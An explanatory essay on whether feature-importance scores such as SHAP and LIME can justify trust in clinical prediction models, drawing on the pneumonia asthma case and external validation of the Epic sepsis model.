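# When experts disagree about which inputs matter: the subjectivity of feature importance and trust in a model

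## What a feature-importance score is, and what it means to trust a model

A feature-importance score measures how much one input contributed to a predictive model's output. Developers in medicine, finance and law increasingly show these scores beside a model's predictions so that users can judge whether to rely on the model. But users often disagree about which inputs should matter, so it is unclear how much trust a list of important inputs can justify.

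Suppose a hospital's software flags an 81-year-old woman, two days after abdominal surgery, as likely to deteriorate within eight hours. The warning lists three contributing features: a raised respiratory rate, falling blood pressure and her age. Her nurse thinks these are the right three. The doctor on call accepts the first two but objects to age, since nearly everyone on the ward is old. He is worried instead about her lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The model ranked lactate fourth. Both clinicians agree that she needs watching, but they disagree about which features the warning should be based on.

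The patient is invented, but this kind of software is ordinary. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* defines clinical deterioration as a patient's move from their current state of health to a worse one, with a greater risk of adverse events and death. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* reports that hundreds of hospitals use one product that predicts it, the Epic Deterioration Index. In *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment*, Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2022) present a prediction tool that also shows staff the main factors behind each warning.

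### How a feature gets its score

A model here is a rule that takes a set of features (inputs such as age, heart rate or lactate) and returns a number, for instance a probability of deterioration. An importance ranking sorts the features by the size of their importance scores. A local score concerns one prediction, such as the warning about this woman, and a global score concerns the model's predictions overall. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature can matter globally but be unimportant in a particular case, or the reverse. Dialysis may hardly matter across a whole hospital, where few patients need it, and still dominate the prediction for those few.

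The oldest kind of score is the regression coefficient. In a linear model, the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and a feature's coefficient is how much the prediction changes when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. Its size depends on the unit. A coefficient for age in decades is ten times the coefficient for age in years, so raw coefficients are a poor way to rank features unless the features share a common scale.

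Permutation importance works on any model. An analyst shuffles one feature's values, such as lactate measurements, among the patients and records how much the model's error grows. The result is a global score.

LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, gives local scores. It generates many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real case. The scores are the coefficients of the linear model. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

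SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, starts from the average prediction, the best guess about a patient of whom one knows nothing. It then divides the gap between that baseline and the actual prediction among the features. The rule for dividing it is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it shares out a joint payoff among the players:

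$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *d* features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to *S*. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front of the brackets is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when the features become known in random order. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in the prediction when feature *i* becomes known, taken over all possible orders.

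Suppose a model uses only two features, respiratory rate and blood pressure, and the average patient's risk is 5%. Knowing the woman's respiratory rate alone raises it to 15%, and knowing her blood pressure alone raises it to 10%. Knowing both raises it to 40%, because the two together increase the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. If respiratory rate comes first, it adds 10 points and blood pressure then adds 25. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 5 and respiratory rate then adds 30. Averaged over the two orders, respiratory rate adds 20 points and blood pressure adds 15, which sum to the 35 points between 5% and 40%.

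Even in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value differs from its coefficient. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the features are independent, the SHAP value is the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. A patient with an exactly average heart rate therefore gets a heart-rate SHAP value of zero, however large the coefficient. Both the coefficient and the SHAP value are defensible measures of how important heart rate is.

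Local scores can also be combined into a global picture, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes. This is usually done by averaging the sizes of a feature's SHAP values over many patients. Zhang, Xu and Smith's *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) discusses one such ranking, for a model that predicts *E. coli* infection and was built from the records of 52,554 intensive-care patients. The most influential features were gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium level. The paper warns against reading such a list as a list of causes, because a high SHAP value can reflect only an association, confounding or an artefact of the data. Sedative use, for example, could be a marker of sicker patients. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses the term "model reliance" rather than "importance", to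 make clear that it means how much a model's accuracy depends on a variable.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for an importance ranking depends mostly on how well it matches their expectations. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) observes that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases. The same three features can therefore be plausible to the nurse and implausible to the doctor.

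An explanation can have either quality without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome to be predicted. If a model trained on that dataset predicted mainly from the ID number, a ranking that put the ID number first would be faithful but implausible. Doctors would find a ranking led by temperature and white-cell count plausible, but it would misdescribe the model.

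Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when the stakes are high, as when a judge reads an explanation of a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending. People can't detect the problem by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, one clinician looking at a SHAP chart said they would also expect NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to be most relevant: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." The remark is evidence that the explanation was plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the explanation was faithful.

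An explanation's effect on users' decisions is worth measuring, but better decisions do not show that the explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would accept right answers more often and perform better, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

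The accuracy of a prediction is also separate from the correctness of its explanation. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* examined clinicians' views on a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The study deliberately used cases in which the prediction was accurate but the explanations varied in correctness.

### Trust, warranted trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a model when something is at stake. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that trust is not involved when a user has nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure it. They also argue that trust always concerns something specific the model is supposed to do, which they call a contract. The nurse may trust the software to notice failing breathing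 without trusting it to notice a stroke.

Trust is something the user has, while trustworthiness is the model's ability to keep the contract. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the model worse (or better), and measuring again. If a doctor trusts a model because of its attractive screen layout, that trust will remain when the predictions get worse, so it was unwarranted even if the original model was excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Trust that comes from an importance ranking is unwarranted for the same reason, unless the ranking looks different when the model is worse.

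Reliance is what a person does with a model's output, whether they follow it, adjust it or overrule it. (The "model reliance" in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* is a different concept, a property of models.) Reliance does not always match trust. A doctor who distrusts the software may still answer every alert because hospital policy requires it, and a nurse who trusts it may ignore an alert about a patient a consultant has just examined.

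### Disagreements between methods, between models and between experts

The quarrel between the nurse and the doctor is easy to confuse with disagreements that arise inside the software.

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction from the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often run into this. The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree when they differed in their top features, the order of those features or the direction of their effects. They did not compare the scores themselves, because 24 of the 25 thought that raw values from different methods were not comparable. Krishna and colleagues then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that used seven features to sort defendants by risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of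 methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for at least some defendants. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely. Disagreement does not prove that one method is wrong, because different methods can measure different things.

Many different models may predict about equally well from the same data while relying on different features, so their importance scores can differ even when the explanation method stays the same. Researchers call such a collection of models a Rashomon set. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a comparison by Stenwig and colleagues of several models that predict death in intensive care. The models' SHAP rankings often differed from one another and from established clinical knowledge.

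Experts can disagree about which features ought to count, regardless of how a model uses them. *EXAGREE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) groups conflicts between methods and between models as "technical disagreement" and treats "stakeholder disagreement" separately. Replacing SHAP with LIME, or retraining the model, might rank lactate above age on the woman's alert. The doctor would then have the list he wanted, but he and the nurse would still disagree just as much about which features ought to count.

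### Putting a number on agreement

Two statistics recur in studies of agreement. Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. It runs from 1, for identical rankings, to −1, for reversed ones. Suppose that the nurse and the doctor each rank four features:

| Feature | Nurse's rank | Doctor's rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
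| Blood pressure | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Lactate | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 2. With *n* features and no ties, the formula is

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = 0.8$$

This apparently strong agreement is weak evidence because there are only four features. Of their 24 possible orders, 4 correlate with the nurse's order at 0.8 or more, so a doctor who ranked the features at random would agree at least this closely one time in six.

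Kappa compares decisions, such as yes or no, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. A value of 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Ask the nurse and the doctor, for each feature, whether it belongs among the top three. They agree on respiratory rate and blood pressure and disagree on age and lactate, so their observed agreement is 0.5. Each says yes to three features out of four. By chance alone both would say yes 9/16 of the time and both would say no 1/16 of the time, which makes an expected agreement of 0.625. Then

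$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}} = \frac{0.5-0.625}{1-0.625} \approx -0.33$$

The same two opinions yield a high rank correlation and a kappa below chance. A third measure, the share of top features that the two lists have in common, gives two thirds. It is one of six measures that Krishna and colleagues use. All three figures are correct. Swapping two neighbouring features barely lowers a rank correlation, but it lowers kappa sharply if the cut-off for the list falls between them. The small example exaggerates this difference. With twenty features, the same swap would give a rank correlation of almost 1 and a kappa of about 0.61. Still, it is hard to interpret a figure for how far experts agree without knowing what the experts had to do.

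Li and colleagues also use rank correlation to measure explanations. Faithfulness is the correlation between the displayed ranking and the model's actual ranking, when that ranking is known. Plausibility is the correlation between the displayed ranking and the one a given stakeholder prefers. If the model's ranking and the stakeholder's ranking differ, no display can score 1 on both.

### Four views on what trust can rest on

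One view is that experts should be able to recognise what a model relies on. Zhang and colleagues accordingly advise developers to reconsider a model if clinically implausible features dominate it without justification. *Trust in AI* (2022) instead argues that trust should rest on a model's tested behaviour, and that insight into its workings is neither necessary nor sufficient. Sarpong and Commey argue that an importance ranking has a meaning, and so can be right or wrong, only relative to stated assumptions, such as the baseline. When several models predict about equally well, Li and colleagues propose choosing the one whose ranking best matches the judgement of the expert who has to use it.

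## The view that experts should recognise what a model relies on

Zhang and colleagues advise reconsidering a model if clinically implausible features dominate it. This advice assumes that experts can spot faults that testing misses. The argument is that a model can predict well for reasons that will stop holding once a hospital acts on its predictions. Testing the model on data from the same source won't expose this, because the same patterns hold there. But an expert who sees which features drive the predictions, and in which direction, can notice that something is wrong.

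The main example is a pneumonia project from the mid-1990s, in which doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh wanted a model to identify patients who could safely recover at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) point out in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that home treatment is safer as well as cheaper for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous, particularly for people with weak immune systems.

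*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes a database of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. Clinical experts chose 46 variables with a known or suspected link to mortality, including asthma. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on a random 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%. The models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, so the test gave little reason to prefer any one of them.

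One of the eight was a program that learned if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the doctors wanted about 99% of the patients classified as low-risk to survive. One set of rules met that target, putting 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, of whom 15 died. But all 1,521 had been in hospital. As Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledge, using the rules to send patients home assumes that low-risk patients would do as well there. Testing on more patients from the same database could not check that assumption.

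### The asthma rule

According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The 1995 paper lists asthma among the program's inputs but does not print this rule, so the account of its discovery comes from Caruana, who worked on the project. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real.

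Their explanation was that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their death rate below average. Caruana adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

Some invented numbers show how this misleads a model. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if their doctors sent them home, but only 5% die because they get intensive care. Among other patients, who get ordinary hospital care, 11% die. The database contains the 5% and the 11%, so a model correctly learns that asthma goes with a lower death rate. If a hospital then sends asthmatic patients home because the model calls them low-risk, 20% of them die. The model has estimated one quantity and the hospital needs another:

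$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, usual care})\quad\text{versus}\quad P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, sent home})$$

None of the 46 variables recorded treatment, so no model trained on them could tell the two apart.

The 2015 paper states the treatment explanation as fact, whereas the 2017 account presents it as the doctors' informed guess. Neither reports checking it against treatment records. The explanation is still plausible, and the argument requires only that something about these patients' care, rather than asthma itself, lowered their risk.

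Nobody saw the asthma pattern in the project's neural network, which was too complex to read. The team inferred that the network had learned it too, because it was trained on the same data. They could have fixed that fault, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they didn't know what else needed fixing. It might have learned, for example, that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment. In a later keynote, Caruana (2017) asked what other "bad patterns" were missing from the rules.

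The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a developer could correct this by changing one coefficient from negative to positive or zero. The loss in accuracy depended on the dataset. Caruana and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one pneumonia dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the gap was about 0.02.

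The clue in this case was the direction of asthma's effect. Doctors could have missed the problem in a ranking that showed only the size of each effect, because they would have expected to see asthma on the list. SHAP values have a sign, so unlike permutation importance, they could show that asthma was lowering a patient's predicted risk.

### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on the same patients. It is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which calculates the probability of death, *p*, by adding up separate terms:

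$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here β₀ is a constant that reflects the overall death rate, each *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve of any shape for one feature, and each *f<sub>ij</sub>* is a map for a pair of features. A doctor can see from each curve how much it adds to or subtracts from the risk. The age curve, for instance, is at about −0.25 for patients under 50, which multiplies their odds of dying by 0.78. It reaches about +0.35 at 85, which multiplies the odds by 1.42. The full model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

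The new model learned the asthma pattern again, which confirms that it was in the data. A simple repair was to delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana thinks removing asthma from the data before training would be a worse repair. One likely reason is that correlated features, such as wheezing, might then carry part of the same misleading pattern.

The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating further before anyone edits the terms. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern. Caruana says the rule-learning program had produced no rules about chest pain, so the doctors had nothing to question.

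Another curve, for heart rate, exposed a quirk in the records that a list of important features would not have revealed. The curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the data contained no heart rates in that range. The database had apparently recorded all such rates as zero, meaning normal. Cooper and colleagues note that it also used zero for measurements missing from the medical record.

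### From clinicians' requests to a scoring criterion

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto what they wanted from such tools. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about, and the emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk score for a patient who looked generally well.

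All ten interviewees said they needed to understand which clinically relevant features the model used, and they wanted those features to fit evidence-based practice. They would compare the features with their own judgement, especially when the model disagreed with them. One senior emergency clinician said that if a model departed from the clinical protocol and nobody knew why, "we are going to be nervous". They also wanted explanations so that they could justify their decisions to patients and colleagues.

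As well as asking for recognisable features, the clinicians said they would keep using a tool only if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues also point out that highlighting age is no use, even if age is important to the model, when staff would respond in the same way at any age. The on-call doctor's complaint about the deterioration warning was similar.

The interviews are a useful early record of what clinicians wanted, but only ten took part, and most of them already knew a fair amount about clinical machine learning. They were also discussing imaginary alerts. Their answers do not show whether seeing familiar features would have led them to trust good models more than bad ones.

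*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) proposes 25 measures for comparing models that developers train on large, varied data and then adapt to particular tables, such as a hospital's blood-test results. One measure, Feature Importance Clarity, covers how well a model identifies the features behind a prediction and whether clinical experts would expect those features. In the paper's iron deficiency example, a model that relies mainly on haemoglobin and ferritin (a protein that stores iron) counts as more trustworthy than one that relies on a feature with no clear clinical rationale. The measure has a weight of 5, the highest used, in both of the paper's worked examples, iron deficiency and heart failure.

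So far, however, Lotfian Delouee and colleagues have inferred the scores from each model's documented design, not from experts' judgements of its features, and they leave direct measurement to future work. A model starts with 10 points for Feature Importance Clarity and loses one if it lacks explainability tools. A model with these tools could therefore get full marks even if its top features made no sense to a blood specialist. The definition also does not specify whose expectations count when experts disagree.

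The features that experts expect a model to use can be the wrong ones for its task. In the iron-deficiency example, the screening is meant to find patients at an early stage, when their haemoglobin is still above the clinical cut-off. A model that relied mostly on haemoglobin might seem sensible to experts and still miss many of these patients.

### Agreeing only on what is absurd

The view assumes that experts share a standard for which features matter. If they don't, "the features experts would expect" has no single meaning. For example, the nurse would approve a deterioration model that ranks age third, while the doctor would ask the developers to reconsider it.

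A defender of the view can reply that experts need only agree on what is absurd, which is a much weaker requirement than agreeing on a whole ranking. The nurse and the doctor disagree about age and lactate, but both would reject a model that relied on the patient's ID number. Caruana makes a similar point when he says that nobody needs a background in medicine to question the asthma rule. A full ranking would also depend on how importance is measured, and Caruana and colleagues conclude that no single measure is correct or best.

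The weaker requirement also supports less trust, because experts can find nothing absurd in a model and still be far from having a reason to depend on it.

The asthma rule is a hard test for this reply because it looked absurd but was a true pattern in the data. If the team had treated its absurdity as proof of an error, they might have looked for a bug in the program. The doctors knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients, so they understood that the rule described past patients accurately but would be dangerous as a guide to admissions. Caruana notes that an insurance company predicting deaths would do better to keep the asthma effect, since it makes those predictions more accurate. A layperson could have raised the alarm, but deciding what to do about the rule required knowledge of the data and of the model's intended use.

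Experts who look for absurd effects will also miss some faults of this kind. Effective treatment made asthma look protective, which surprised people, but poor treatment could exaggerate a risk that everyone already expects. Caruana and colleagues found a small jump in predicted risk at around age 86 and suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, in ways that make them more likely to die. The jump may instead be an artefact, because the model's estimates are less certain at those ages. But if they are right, the age effect partly reflects how doctors treat the very old, just as the asthma effect reflects intensive care. Experts would miss this fault because they already expect very old patients to be more likely to die of pneumonia.

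Experts who agree that a finding is absurd can also disagree about what should replace it. One doctor might set the asthma term to zero, while another might choose +0.5, which would multiply an asthmatic patient's odds of dying by about 1.65. The database can't show which value is right, because it contains no patients treated at home. The original negative value would probably score better than either on the database's test patients.

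## The view that trust should rest on tested performance

A hospital can judge a model by how often its predictions come true, without asking experts whether it uses the right features. On this view, people should trust a model if it predicts well in the conditions where they will use it, and an importance ranking adds nothing to that record. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version they call computational reliabilism. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way nobody can follow. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

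Staff can judge a program's reliability without examining its internal workings. They can compare its outputs with known answers and experimental data, check that its results are not an artefact of how its developers built it, look at how earlier uses turned out, and ask experts to assess it.

The view has prominent defenders but no consensus behind it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and finds no agreement and no trend over time. It identifies the ethicist Alex John London as the leading figure among those who put accuracy first.

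### A ranking does not show whether a model is right

Suppose two models start from an average risk of 5%. For the 81-year-old woman, both rank respiratory rate first, blood pressure second and age third. One model adds 20, 10 and 5 percentage points for these features and predicts a 40% risk of deterioration. The other adds 40, 20 and 10 points and predicts 75%. Their rankings are identical, so a nurse reassured by one would be equally reassured by the other. If 40 in every 100 such patients deteriorate, the second model is badly wrong. The nurse could see that the models differ if the scores were shown beside the ranking, but would need patients' outcomes to tell which is right.

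Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that an explanation can be persuasive even when it gives little evidence that the prediction is reliable.

This argument is strong against treating a sensible-looking ranking as evidence of accuracy, but weaker against experts who search a model for signs of trouble. A defender of testing can say that the asthma rule was accurate for hospital patients, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested. But someone has to notice that the test doesn't match the decision, and an odd-looking feature can prompt them to.

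### Explanations of single predictions are unreliable

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticised the "false hope" of current explanation methods in health care. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three critics accept that these methods can help describe a model's general behaviour, but not that they can explain individual predictions. Too often, a user can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible and relies on unwarranted intuition instead. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* likewise concludes that current methods cannot give clinicians the reasons for an individual patient's prediction.

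Some of the evidence comes from heat maps, which are meant to colour the parts of an image that most affected a model's prediction. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a test of seven heat-map methods on X-rays, covering ten common conditions. The heat maps were worse than radiologists at locating the disease. That result is a good reason not to use them to find a lesion, but it doesn't show that they misrepresent the model. If the model had based its prediction on another part of the image, a faithful heat map would also miss the lesion.

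Durán and Jongsma object more generally that a program that explains a black box is itself a program, and users can't see how it works any better than they can see how the original works. They see an appealing chart and believe it represents the model, but the chart gives them no reason to. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports that Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding".

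The objection is strong against methods that approximate a complicated model, but much weaker against models simple enough to be their own explanation. Doctors don't need a second program to explain the predictions of Caruana's later pneumonia model, for instance. Researchers can also test an explanation method on models whose real ranking of inputs they already know. Durán and Jongsma themselves leave some room for explanations. They say that their account does not require transparency, but later suggest adding it to the evidence for a model's reliability, and even call it necessary but not sufficient.

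Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem with individual explanations arises mostly with certain kinds of data, such as images. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so if a heat map highlights a kidney, the user still doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. In a patient's record, each feature has a clear meaning, so a clinician who learns that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense.

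This answers only part of the criticism. A clinician can learn from clear labels what the features are, but not whether their scores are faithful. Krishna and colleagues found conflicting rankings for data of this kind too.

### Medicine already uses treatments it cannot explain

London, as quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, argues that medicine's knowledge of causes is still in its infancy, so doctors routinely make decisions they cannot fully explain. Findings from rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. Another paper in their review lists acetaminophen, metformin and many antidepressants as drugs that doctors prescribe to great effect even though their mechanisms are partly or wholly unclear. If doctors can accept lithium on the evidence of trials, the argument goes, they can accept a model on the same kind of evidence.

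In medicine, acting on plausible explanations has also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. Researchers once expected beta-carotene supplements to help prevent lung cancer, but in a large American trial, high-risk participants who took beta-carotene with a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer than those who did not.

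One rebuttal that Blackman and Veerapen quote calls the comparison with lithium "inapt". A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works but does know what went into the decision to prescribe it. If the patient's age or ethnicity was very poorly represented in the trials, for example, the doctor might decide against it. A doctor using a black-box model doesn't know which factors the model weighed or how heavily.

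The example doesn't quite support the rebuttal, because a doctor can check whether a model's test population included patients like this one without any importance ranking, just as with a drug trial. A stronger argument is that doctors combine a model's output with what they know themselves. If the doctor on call raises the model's estimate because he is worried about the woman's lactate, he may count the lactate twice, since the model has already used it. He could see this risk from a list of the model's inputs, but he would need a faithful importance score to know how large the overlap is.

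Cinà and colleagues object that the comparison relies on a convenient example. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because hospitals want users who understand how the machines can fail. The researchers also argue that ignorance of how a treatment works should be remedied, so it is a poor model for new technology.

The comparison with lithium also sets a standard that many clinical models do not meet. Lithium has been tested in trials, but health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Anyone who appeals to the comparison should be at least as critical of a model's lack of testing as of its lack of explanation.

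### What adequate testing involves

Defenders of this view therefore need to say what counts as a good test. High accuracy on patients from the developer's own database is not enough, and the usual list has five parts:

- External validation measures a model's performance on patients from hospitals that did not supply its training data.
- Calibration compares predicted with observed risks, so that among patients given a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 should deteriorate.
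- Subgroup results report performance separately by age, sex, ethnicity and similar characteristics, because a good average can hide poor predictions for some groups.
- A prospective trial compares patients whose clinicians use the model with patients whose clinicians don't, and measures outcomes such as deaths.
- Monitoring repeats these checks after deployment, since patients, equipment and treatments change.

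The AUC is useful but doesn't replace the other measures. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that hospitals also need to know a model's sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and its positive predictive value (the share of its alerts that are correct). Both depend on the score at which the software raises an alert.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, the company behind the Epic Deterioration Index, released a model to predict it, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. When outside researchers then tested the model at several health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The lowest result was slightly worse than guessing, which would score 0.5.

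One possible reason Wong and colleagues give for the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a risk score that rises after the order may come too late to be useful. An expert shown the model's main features might have spotted this problem, or might have considered antibiotics a reasonable sign of sepsis. External testing measured how badly the model performed without anyone having to decide whether antibiotics were a good predictor.

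Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently in the background, so that the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the site, and the new one did better at every site. To compare sites, the researchers set the alert level at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

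| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Alert score needed to catch 60% | AUC | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged about 163 of the 959 visits without sepsis. So of the 188 flagged visits, 25, or 13%, involved sepsis. Across the four sites, 7% to 14% of the old version's flags were correct.

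Those figures count each visit once. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of scores above the alert level came within four hours before sepsis began. Staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who was about to develop it.

The results also varied by hospital, even though Epic's model had been adjusted to each site's past patients. Emory's alert score of 37 would miss more cases at Michigan, where even a score of 14 caught only 60%. The AUCs leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

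The first version was a penalised logistic regression, similar to the readable model that the pneumonia team chose over a neural network. The second combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to read, but it predicted better. This fits the view that a model's readability doesn't indicate how well it performs. However, Epic also trained the new version on local data and addressed other faults in the old one, so the improvement may not come only from the change in model type.

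The first version stayed in use after its faults were found. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations still used it, while 95, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version. The second version's results cover only prediction. In the cases it caught, it typically raised an alert between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, but a trial would be needed to establish whether the earlier alerts save lives.

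### Settings that nobody has tested

The main reply to this view is that no test covers every setting where people will use a model. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who contrasts models with drugs. Researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, but a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left it unable to grade many of the images.

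Cinà and colleagues take a less favourable view of drug trials, arguing that trial populations are often unrepresentative and that results can go out of date or fail to generalise. If so, drugs and models differ less than the other critic suggests. But tested performance would still not be a complete ground for trust, because trials would leave gaps in both cases.

The Epic results support the premise of this reply, because the same product needed very different alert scores at different hospitals. But they do not show that importance rankings can make up for a lack of testing in a new setting. In Thailand, trying the equipment on site revealed the lighting problem, which a ranking would not have done. The natural response to an untested setting is to test the model there before relying on it.

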